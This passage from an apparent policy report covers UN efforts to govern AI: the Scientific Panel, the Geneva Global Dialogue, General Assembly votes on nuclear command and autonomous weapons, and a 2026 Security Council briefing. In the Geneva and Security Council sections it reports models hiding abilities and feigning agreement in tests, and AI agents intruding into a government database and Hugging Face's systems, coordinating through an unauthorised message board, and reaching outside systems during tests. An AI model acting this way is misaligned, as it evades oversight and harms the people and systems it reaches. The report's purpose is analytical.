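The Compact, an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future, comes closest to the concerns raised at Bletchley. It acknowledges new risks for humanity and the need for human oversight of technology, but it does not describe a catastrophe or a system that escapes control. Its main result for AI was the decision to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, though governments left the details for later.

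The UN General Assembly settled those details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution uses the word "risks" once, in the list of what the panel should study. It lists "robust human oversight" among many topics for the dialogue. The answers to the four questions are therefore no on catastrophic harm, loss of control and common testing, and yes on an international body.

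### How the mandates became narrower

Negotiations on the panel and the dialogue began in New York in January 2025, and successive drafts gradually excluded military AI. The second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the words "non-military domain" only to describe the Compact. The third revision, published on 24 June, applied them to the resolution itself, a change that Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* highlighted at the time. The fourth revision, of 17 July, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept it.

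The exclusion of military uses had a precedent in the American resolution of 2024, which also covered only civilian systems. But a scientific panel's scope matters more than a resolution's. The panel can study whether a commercial model deceives its evaluators or helps a terrorist design a virus, but it has no mandate to study what might happen if an army puts the same model into a missile warning system. The resolution does not define "military purposes", so it is unclear whether the panel can study state cyber operations. Officials preparing the first dialogue, held in July 2026, confirmed that military uses were outside its mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

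Governments also weakened what the dialogue might produce. The United Nations' July draft provided for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration" on the priorities for governing AI, which companies and other stakeholders could also have endorsed. The final text replaced the negotiations with "consultations" and dropped the declaration. The co-chairs of the second dialogue, due in New York in May 2027, are to seek "common understandings" that will feed into a review of the Compact. Diplomats can still put these understandings in writing, but they are no longer required to produce a document for governments to sign.

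Two late changes affected the panel's membership. The Secretary-General, who proposes the 40 members, must give "due consideration" to nominations from governments, and no more than two members may share a nationality. The July draft had limited only the number of members with the same affiliation. The nationality cap stops American or Chinese scientists from dominating the panel, while the nominations give governments a way to influence who joins it, even though members are supposed to serve in a personal capacity.

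The panel's output is limited to one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs. It can therefore report that a danger is growing, but it cannot recommend a threshold or ask to test a model. The dialogue gets up to two days a year. The UN Secretariat must support both within existing resources, and the Assembly may reconsider their terms at the review.

### What each bloc gained

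Developing countries gained the most in the text. The dialogue is to help close digital divides, including through access to high-performance computing, and both the panel and the dialogue must have one co-chair from a developing country. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" without giving up its priorities, chiefly capacity-building and meaningful participation. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* also records that Denmark, speaking for the European Union, had wanted a scientifically independent panel and a dialogue open to more than governments. The EU got both, along with human rights on the agenda.

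The military powers gained the exclusion, though the published drafts do not show who asked for it. The United States got a panel without regulatory powers and a non-binding dialogue. The first topic on the dialogue's list, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, also takes its wording from the title of the 2024 US resolution.

### What the consensus hid

Consensus in the Assembly means that no member insisted on a vote. A government may stay silent because it agrees, because it would lose badly, because the text requires nothing of it, or because it expects a better chance to object later. Consensus can therefore conceal a dispute, as it did with the Pact for the Future. Before the Assembly adopted the Pact without a vote, Russia tried to add an amendment against interference in states' domestic affairs. African countries moved to take no action on the amendment, and their motion passed by 143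 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions.

Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) took the consensus on resolution 79/325 as evidence of "broad support from the international community". American behaviour that day suggests a more cautious reading. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, and cast the only vote against. It could have demanded a vote on the AI resolution and opposed it too. The UN's account of the meeting records no American statement on that resolution, although the Action Plan published a month earlier had attacked the UN's work on AI.

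The objection came in February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. Appointments of this kind usually pass without much notice, but the United States requested a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions:

| Vote | Country | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Against | United States | Sovereignty; "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" |
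| Against | Paraguay | None recorded |
| Abstained | Ukraine | Conflict of interest of the expert nominated by Russia |
| Abstained | Tunisia | None recorded |

These explanations come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate wanted the UN to return to its "core missions", such as peace and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything, so the objection makes more sense as a refusal to let the UN become the place where rules might one day start, which fits the administration's position elsewhere. The objection does not address whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

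Ukraine's abstention was also unrelated to AI risk. Its delegate supported the panel but said the Russian nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank.

Some of the panel's supporters wanted different things from it. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain wanted its members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. The Group of 77 and Mexico mainly regretted that there had been a vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, the Associated Press reported. The 117 votes in favour were a large majority of those cast, but they represented only about three-fifths of the UN's members because 72 did not vote.

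A larger split appeared in late November 2026, when Russia put a draft to the Second Committee, which handles economic questions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and dealt with support for the panel and the dialogue. It passed by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though the Russian newspaper Vek gives 42 abstentions. Nobody had asked for a vote on almost the same subject in August 2025.

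States opposed the draft for different reasons. The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate digital policy process before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly on procedural grounds. Zambia abstained because developing countries had no secured funding to participate properly in the second dialogue. In remarks carried by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, portrayed the result as a victory for states that want a digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations. Judging by the reasons they gave, many of the 57 states that voted against the draft were defending the existing process from Russia, but the United States, which also voted against,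 rejected that process too.

### Nuclear command

On 1 December 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which addresses the catastrophic danger of AI in nuclear command systems. Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, none of which has nuclear weapons, led the effort, according to fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025).

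The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two ways AI could contribute to nuclear war. It could shorten the time for decisions and reduce human oversight, or it could produce false outputs with "serious and catastrophic outcomes", such as accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that rule out AI systems initiating a launch decision on their own. Like the other resolutions, it is only a recommendation.

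The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the text or abstained. China did not vote against it, so it must have abstained.

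Three of the resolution's opponents, the United States, Britain and France, had already accepted much of its substance. The resolution takes note of the 2024 statement by China and the United States on human control over nuclear use, and of a similar policy shared by Britain and France. Its demand is broader than the Chinese-American statement because it covers the whole chain of sensors, software and communications as well as the decision to launch, which could explain an American objection. This explains the British and French votes less well, since their policy already promises human involvement in actions "critical to informing" a decision. Britain and France may have objected to the request to publish doctrine, or to the opening paragraph, which calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. A government that relies on nuclear deterrence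 would find that hard to endorse, regardless of its views on AI.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

On the same day, the Assembly adopted two texts on other military uses of AI. The broader one, on AI in the military domain, set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, when only North Korea and Russia opposed it in committee. In 2025 the United States voted no, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The talks fall far short of such a regime, but the US delegation was objecting to what they might lead to.

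The other resolution concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. It passed by 164 votes to 6, with Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against. Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained. The dangers listed in the resolution include an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons to non-state actors, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The passage listing these dangers does not describe them as catastrophic, though they could lead to catastrophe. Support was also high in earlier years, with 152 votes in favour in 2023 and 166 in 2024, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

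In the resolution, the General Assembly asked the parties to an existing weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement. In November 2026 the parties agreed only to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Opposition from countries including the United States and Russia had weakened the text, which left open whether the rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The large majorities in the General Assembly had not given the other states much leverage over the main arms producers.

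### The votes beside the summit signatures

A dash in this table means that the country neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, which usually means a vote in favour.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul ministers' statement | Nuclear command | Military AI | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Signed | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Signed | Signed | Against | Against | Against |
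| United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Against | – | – |
| France | Signed | Signed | Against | – | – |
| China | Signed | Not signed | Abstained | – | Abstained |
| Russia | Not signed | Not signed | Against | Against | Against |

All six endorsed the New Delhi declaration less than three months after these votes.

The American row partly reflects a change of government, since Biden's officials signed the summit texts and Trump's cast the votes. Britain and France are better evidence of how positions at the summits differ from votes at the UN. Both had recognised that AI might do catastrophic harm and say they keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, but they would not accept a demand from other states to do so. The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul statement mostly concern models that companies build, whereas resolution 80/23 concerns the governments' own weapons.

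The votes in favour need to be interpreted just as carefully. None of the 118 supporters of the nuclear resolution had to change a command system, so it required less of them than the Seoul statement would have required of a country with a frontier developer. The resolution on autonomous weapons affects many more armies, but it called only for talks to continue.

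## The first UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly had created the year before. They gave speeches but had nothing to vote on or sign, and the two co-chairs later wrote a summary in their own name. Scientists warned the meeting that AI could do catastrophic harm. Few governments took up the warning, and the co-chairs did not include it among the four points on which they saw agreement emerging.

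### How the meeting worked

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the Dialogue. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) interprets the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to move influence away from the Western governments that usually dominate such forums. More than half of the written suggestions sent in beforehand came from Asia and Africa.

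The organisers divided the discussion into four themes, each chaired by one government and one outside organisation, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* explains. The times below come from eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The last column is based on the chairs' remarks to the closing plenary in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

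| Theme | Time | Chairs | Main points reported back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and implications | 2 hours | Gabon; the company Yellow.ai | Use AI wisely instead of racing to be first; adapt it to local needs |
| AI divides and capacity | 2 hours | Senegal; DiploFoundation | Gaps in access, funding, skills, language and knowledge |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | 3 hours | Costa Rica; Partnership on AI | Shared evaluation methods, incident reports, clear responsibility for AI agents |
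| Human rights | 3 hours | Spain; Lawyers Hub | Children, AI workers, funding for rights groups, visas |

Safety therefore got more time than access or capacity did. But its session ran at the same time as the one on human rights, so a government with a single delegate could attend only one.

Governments also spoke in plenary sessions on both days. Each country had three minutes, or five if a head of state or government spoke, after which the microphones switched off automatically.

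CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 people took part. At the close, Tammsaar had cited more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 member states. The figures probably differ because some who registered did not attend. On the lower count, about thirty UN members sent no delegation.

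Linda Bonyo of Lawyers Hub, who co-chaired the human rights theme, told the closing plenary that visa refusals had kept out African participants, including an AI worker. Such refusals weaken the meeting's main claim, which is that everyone can attend.

### The Scientific Panel's first report

The Scientific Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, joined them in New York on 1 July to present the Panel's preliminary report. In the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he called the Panel the first global, fully independent scientific body of its kind. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Members wrote it in about six weeks and included only findings that all of them accepted.

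UN Geneva's *AI Governance* quotes the Panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". The warning covers both loss of control and misuse, and is plainer than anything in the Assembly's resolutions on civilian AI. But the Panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so governments did not endorse the warning by nominating them.

According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Bengio told the meeting on 6 July that no known technique guarantees that an AI system will follow human instructions, norms or laws, and that this matters more as systems become more powerful. He also described frontier models that pretend to agree with the tester, and models that recognise tests and hide their abilities. China's Framework 3.0 also described models hiding their abilities in tests two months later. Hidden abilities would weaken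 any agreement based on capability thresholds, because a model could have a dangerous ability and still officially be below the threshold.

The Panel's group on AI science added that safety checks rely on developers' goodwill and information only they hold, not on rigorous outside audits. Nobody has an established way to monitor systems in which several AI agents work together. Balaraman Ravindran, who spoke for the group on security and the environment, listed loss of control among the failures of alignment, along with bias, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He also cited studies in which up to 84% of attacks on deployed coding agents succeeded.

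The Panel's most concrete example of severe risk was in cybersecurity, where a frontier model had recently found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most secure operating systems in the world. Ressa pointed out that the ability that lets a defender find and fix such a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. None of the presenters mentioned biological weapons. Severe risk was only one part of the presentation, and other groups covered science and health, the economy, democracy, culture and children, and the measurement of governance.

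Governments mostly received the report politely. Ireland, Czechia and Namibia welcomed it. The EU called the findings an important contribution and, in the written version of its speech (*Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026), insisted that the Panel work free of external pressure. Britain hoped that the Panel would give all countries a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. None of the five repeated the warning about catastrophic harm. The United States, which had voted against the Panel's membership in February, did not mention the report in its speech.

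### The governments' speeches

Twenty-six governments and the EU spoke in the government plenary on the second afternoon. None of them warned of catastrophe or described AI systems escaping human control. Germany came closest, asking for AI that stays "a tool in human hands" and announcing a national institute to evaluate advanced systems.

An American representative spoke that afternoon, although Aneja and Gupta write of "the absence of the United States". She talked mainly about getting more people to use AI and sharing American technology with partner countries. On security, she said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach agile enough to keep up. Unlike American officials earlier in New Delhi and later in September, she did not attack the UN or say that her government rejected global governance.

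The EU said frontier AI was reaching abilities that had been unimaginable months or even weeks earlier. It listed "considerable societal risks", including harm to children, attacks on power grids, energy use, financial instability and the loss of creators' income. It also called for countries to share information quickly and prepare together for developments in frontier AI, but did not propose a way to do so.

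India named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as its principles, but said the Global South could not take part meaningfully until countries closed the gaps in capacity. Its minister called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although it had no decision-making power.

China had set out its position in September 2025, when the UN launched the Dialogue. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) reports that China wanted all countries to participate equally, have an equal say in decisions and benefit equally. In Geneva, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the Panel, presented the Panel's findings on measuring AI governance and called for a fair framework, but he attended as a scientist, not as a representative of his government.

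Neither China nor Brazil spoke in the second afternoon's government plenary. This is weak evidence of their views, because governments also spoke on the first day and the chairs ran out of time before everyone could speak. Both countries have centres in a UN-supported network for building AI capacity, and Senegal spoke for the network that afternoon.

African governments were more concerned about exclusion. Uganda, which supported a separate statement by the African Group, said the continent had less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Zimbabwe backed Guterres's proposal for a global fund for AI. Malawi's minister described the choice facing poorer countries as "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". He complained that Malawi, which lacks reliable electricity, affordable data and enough trained people, must meet the same standards as rich countries, though he did not dismiss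 the dangers.

Small states had different priorities. The Maldives asked the countries at the frontier to build AI "as a bridge, not as a wall". Singapore, which has more technical capacity than most small states, described its work on common methods for testing generative AI. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study of a possible global treaty on AI risks.

A few speakers in other sessions went further. Georgia's president called for "effectively preventing existential risks", but he worried most about AI gaining control over language and culture and about a new "digital tyranny". Austria wanted a binding global framework, mainly to protect human rights and democracy. Romania asked for restraint where AI's destructive potential is greatest and welcomed talks between the leading AI powers.

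The fullest account of loss of control came from outside government. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told the closing panel that the leading companies were using their own AI to speed up AI development. This gives machines more autonomy, which makes them more useful but harder to control. He wanted international pressure on the companies to move at a safe pace, because their leaders say competition prevents them from slowing down alone.

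### Testing and thresholds

In his opening speech, Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and shared methods to evaluate and verify their risks. His requests on child safety were more specific. He asked companies to test any AI system that children can access, to block and report sexual images of children, and to connect children in distress to human help.

Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI chaired the safety theme. They told the closing plenary that countries needed shared evaluation methods, independent assessment and incident reports, so they could learn from one another's failures. They also wanted a minimum baseline built on existing commitments, and closer links between the Panel and the network of safety institutes. Their report to the plenary did not mention catastrophic harm or capability thresholds.

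Eleven weeks later, *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, a commentary by co-chairs Finlay and Bogantes Zamora (2026), argued that developers should release new systems only after independent tests "against agreed thresholds of what they can do". It linked this argument to the warnings from AI company leaders that September. The proposal is close to what the Seoul ministers had planned in 2024, but it is the view of the two chairs, not of the governments that had met in Geneva.

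Five civil society coalitions had asked for more in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which urged the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoriums on some uses of AI, including systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It also asked for a precautionary approach to all AI development. Most of the report concerns human rights, data, gender and the environment, so here too catastrophic risk was one concern among many.

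### The co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs' four points of convergence, as published in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are that:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just access
- gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills determine who can develop, govern and benefit from AI
- human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system
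- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together

The first two points are mostly about capacity and access, and the third covers only human rights and children. No point is devoted to the safety theme, which was titled "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches". Only the second half of that title is reflected, in a passage of the fourth point about making different countries' rules work together. The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the four points.

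| Question | Scientific Panel's report | Four points of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Names catastrophic harm | Yes | No |
| Names loss of control | Yes, as harm that AI causes "on its own" | No |
| Commits governments to common testing or thresholds | No: it makes no specific policy recommendations | No |
| Supports an international body | No | Partly: the UN as a "convening platform" |

The four points record only where the co-chairs saw agreement. Tammsaar had promised that the summary would also reflect the diversity of views. But CADE lists much the same recurring themes (divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation) and does not include catastrophic risk.

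### Does universal membership dilute the subject?

The Geneva meeting seems to confirm Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction after the Paris summit that a programme combining extreme risks with inclusion and growth would be weak on the risks. A minister with three minutes to speak will usually talk about the most pressing problem at home, which for most UN members is not AI models deceiving their evaluators. The British government, which had started the Bletchley process, used its time to talk about African languages, AI laboratories and a maternal health service in Kenya.

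However, the breadth of the agenda and the search for agreement may matter more than the number of members. Only ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul leaders' declaration, and it did not name catastrophic harm either. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on nuclear command did name "catastrophic outcomes", but it had a single subject and went to a vote. The Geneva co-chairs had four broad themes and were looking for points that almost nobody would dispute, so they would probably have written something similar for forty countries.

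Aneja and Gupta instead think the Dialogue treats access to AI as good in itself and pays too little attention to the companies that build potentially harmful systems and the governments that promote or misuse them. They also point out that it cannot turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want mandatory disclosures, enforceable red lines and more influence for civil society, rather than a smaller meeting.

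Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, defended the format by pointing to "the legitimacy of its universality", since all 193 member states can discuss AI together nowhere else. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, answered doubts about the UN's mandate by citing the Charter's commitment to cooperation on international economic and social problems. Her argument is a reasonable legal reply to the American complaint that the UN had exceeded its powers, but is unlikely to persuade Washington.

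Legitimacy could make some rules more effective. Companies sell the same models in most countries, so a dangerous failure could first appear anywhere, and an incident reporting system would work better if every government used it. Governments are also more likely to enforce a standard they helped to write. Many other countries would see a threshold set by ten rich countries as the barrier to development that BRICS leaders have warned about.

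But even a rule with the support of 190 countries would do little about frontier AI if the United States and China stayed out. FES Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes an event where the treaty banning landmines was used as an example of how small and medium-sized states can work with campaigners to contain extreme risks. The United States, China and Russia never joined that treaty, but it still achieved a great deal because many other countries had mines to give up. By contrast, nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China.

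A small group could draft the technical rules and bring them to the whole UN for approval. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was made in roughly this way. A committee of eighteen countries, led by the United States and the Soviet Union, did most of the drafting, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a related approach, a single framework with separate annexes for governments to negotiate. The framework would include a common method for evaluating frontier models and link governance to fairer access. That link would give poorer countries a reason to support rules on extreme risk, and the separate annexes would mean that each text didn't have to cover every issue.

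The evidence for dilution is stronger for now. The Geneva points already leave out severe risk, and the benefits of legitimacy depend on a rule that nobody has drafted. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, possibly on the 3rd and 4th, and the Panel should have another report ready. Tammsaar said that governments should arrive with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments" instead of restated principles. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to create a formal channel for getting the Panel's evidence to the diplomats before then. Tallinn doubted that an annual process could keep up with a technology that changes every quarter.

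## AI in the UN Security Council

The UN Security Council can order every government to act, which no summit, Assembly vote or Geneva dialogue can do. It has held four formal meetings on AI since July 2023 without using that power. On 23 September 2026, at its first meeting about the safety of frontier models, the heads of three AI companies asked for international rules. The five permanent members broadly accepted that people should stay in control of AI, but they disagreed about who should ensure this.

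### How the Council can bind states, and how a veto stops it

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council decides whether something threatens the peace. When it finds a threat, Chapter VII lets it impose sanctions, authorise force, or make demands that all 193 members must carry out. It usually acts against a particular country or armed group, but it has occasionally made rules for all states. Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, ordered them to cut off money for terrorism. Resolution 1540, from 2004, ordered them to pass laws barring non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

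Resolution 1540 covers biological weapons however people make them, so states must already outlaw a terrorist group's use of a chatbot to build one. A new resolution could also require states to have frontier models tested before release for the ability to help build such weapons. It would bind countries that have never attended an AI summit, and no parliament would need to ratify it.

A substantive Security Council decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Nearly all frontier models come from the United States and China, so either of the two governments whose companies an AI rule would affect most could block it alone. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions such as holding a meeting, which is partly why the Council has often discussed AI without deciding anything.

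The Council is also poorly suited to some AI incidents. *Aware but Unwired*, a study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors whose actions can be attributed to them. On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent from OpenAI, an American company, had got into a government health statistics database. Apparently no government had ordered the intrusion. The Council has long experience with attacks by one state on another, but almost none with incidents like this.

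### Counting the meetings

| Date | Convened by | Format | Outside briefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | Yann LeCun; Fei-Fei Li |
| 24 September 2025 | Republic of Korea | Open debate | Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Briefing | Yoshua Bengio; Sam Altman; Dario Amodei; Clément Delangue |

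The United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* describes the Council's 2023 meeting as its first formal one on AI. The September 2026 meeting was the fourth, although Zhang called it the second in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The meetings are easy to miscount because AI has no separate agenda item. The Council discusses it under "Maintenance of international peace and security", which also covers many other subjects.

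Security Council members have also discussed AI in informal sessions. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists a December 2023 session on AI and hate speech, organised by Albania and the United Arab Emirates. Members also held an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026 about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. A formal open debate on 24 November 2026 dealt largely with AI, though its subject was technological change more broadly.

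### The permanent members before 2026

In July 2023, less than four months before Bletchley, James Cleverly chaired a Security Council meeting on AI for Britain and called for urgent work on global governance. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said AI must not become a "runaway horse". He wanted people to be able to stop it at critical moments and the UN to have the central role in setting principles. The American delegate asked countries to cooperate, chiefly against AI's dangers to human rights, and France favoured an ethical and responsible approach. Russia, by contrast, doubted that anyone knew enough about AI to treat it as a threat to global stability, and preferred to leave the discussion to specialist bodies.

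The American position changed most after that. In December 2024, at a meeting chaired by Antony Blinken, the British deputy ambassador thanked the United States for its "international leadership" in governing AI (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Nine months later, under a new president, the American delegate told the Council that "so-called 'existential risks'" were one of several "ideological fixations" that endangered progress. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* also records that in the same debate Russia raised concerns about lost jobs and a wider digital divide, and Britain forecast a world "flooded with super-powerful AI".

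### The briefers of 23 September 2026

France used its month as Council president to call the 2026 meeting during the General Assembly's busiest week. The meeting followed several AI incidents that summer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days in July. OpenAI had also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software code, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during tests. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's Scientific Panel had just described how the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

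Bengio told the Council that the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the evidence. He rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He asked governments to license frontier AI, a stronger demand than any reported from the company leaders.

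Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI". He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. This rule would restrict his own company, but its effect depends heavily on who judges the evidence. He also wanted common international standards for measuring what models can do, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share information about weaknesses.

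Amodei's proposals, as listed in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), become harder to accept as they go on:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons
- ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify one another's promises
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of serious incidents

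The ban would add little to governments' existing obligations, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any means. Verifying compliance would require governments to let outsiders examine models they regard as strategic assets.

Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, had been attacked in July, thought instead that the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He objected to basing policy on fear and science-fiction imagery, and wanted more open-source AI. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, which suggests that tighter safeguards don't always make people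 safer. Delangue also suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that outsiders could work out how an attack happened.

The four briefers disagreed about openness and fear, but all wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Of their requests, this one came closest to being met. Within days, the United States and China announced a channel for incidents, though it connects only those two governments and the Council has no role in it.

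Global Times had expected the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot to brief the Council too. Xinhua's list of briefers includes neither.

### The permanent members' answers

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the dawn of the atomic age and said that countries must regulate it now, as they had regulated the atom. He argued that developers should not increase AI's abilities faster than people learn to understand, evaluate and control the risks. He urged governments to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. France justified the Council's involvement by arguing that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise that could serve harmful ends. This argument is shrewd because it ties AI to dangers that the Council already handles, but it covers misuse much better than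 loss of control.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the companies' warnings: "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe, that companies are transparent and that countries can cope with accidents. But he looked to the G20 rather than the Security Council to pursue this. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that he promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, aiming for a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and no member has a formal veto. However, it works by consensus, so any member can still hold up a text, and its agreements are not legally binding.

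Michael Kratsios spoke for the United States a day after Trump had rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", and he offered to share the technology's benefits with allies and partners. He added that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The policy was the same as in 2025, but Kratsios treated control as a worry that needed an answer, whereas the 2025 American speech had called existential risk an ideological fixation.

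China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI's "inherent and derived" risks. China's safety framework lists AI breaking away from human control among the derived risks, so he may well have had that in mind. But in Xinhua's Chinese report of his speech, his demand that humans keep the final decision comes in a passage about military AI. China therefore spoke more plainly about runaway AI in the Council in 2023 than in 2026, although by then the evidence had grown and its domestic framework had become more explicit.

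Fu was much more direct about institutions. He wanted the UN to be the main channel, with a larger voice for developing countries, and he called for a global framework "with broad consensus" soon. He also promoted WAICO, the new organisation in Shanghai. He defended each country's right to choose its own AI products and condemned exclusive "small circles", a complaint plainly aimed at American export policy.

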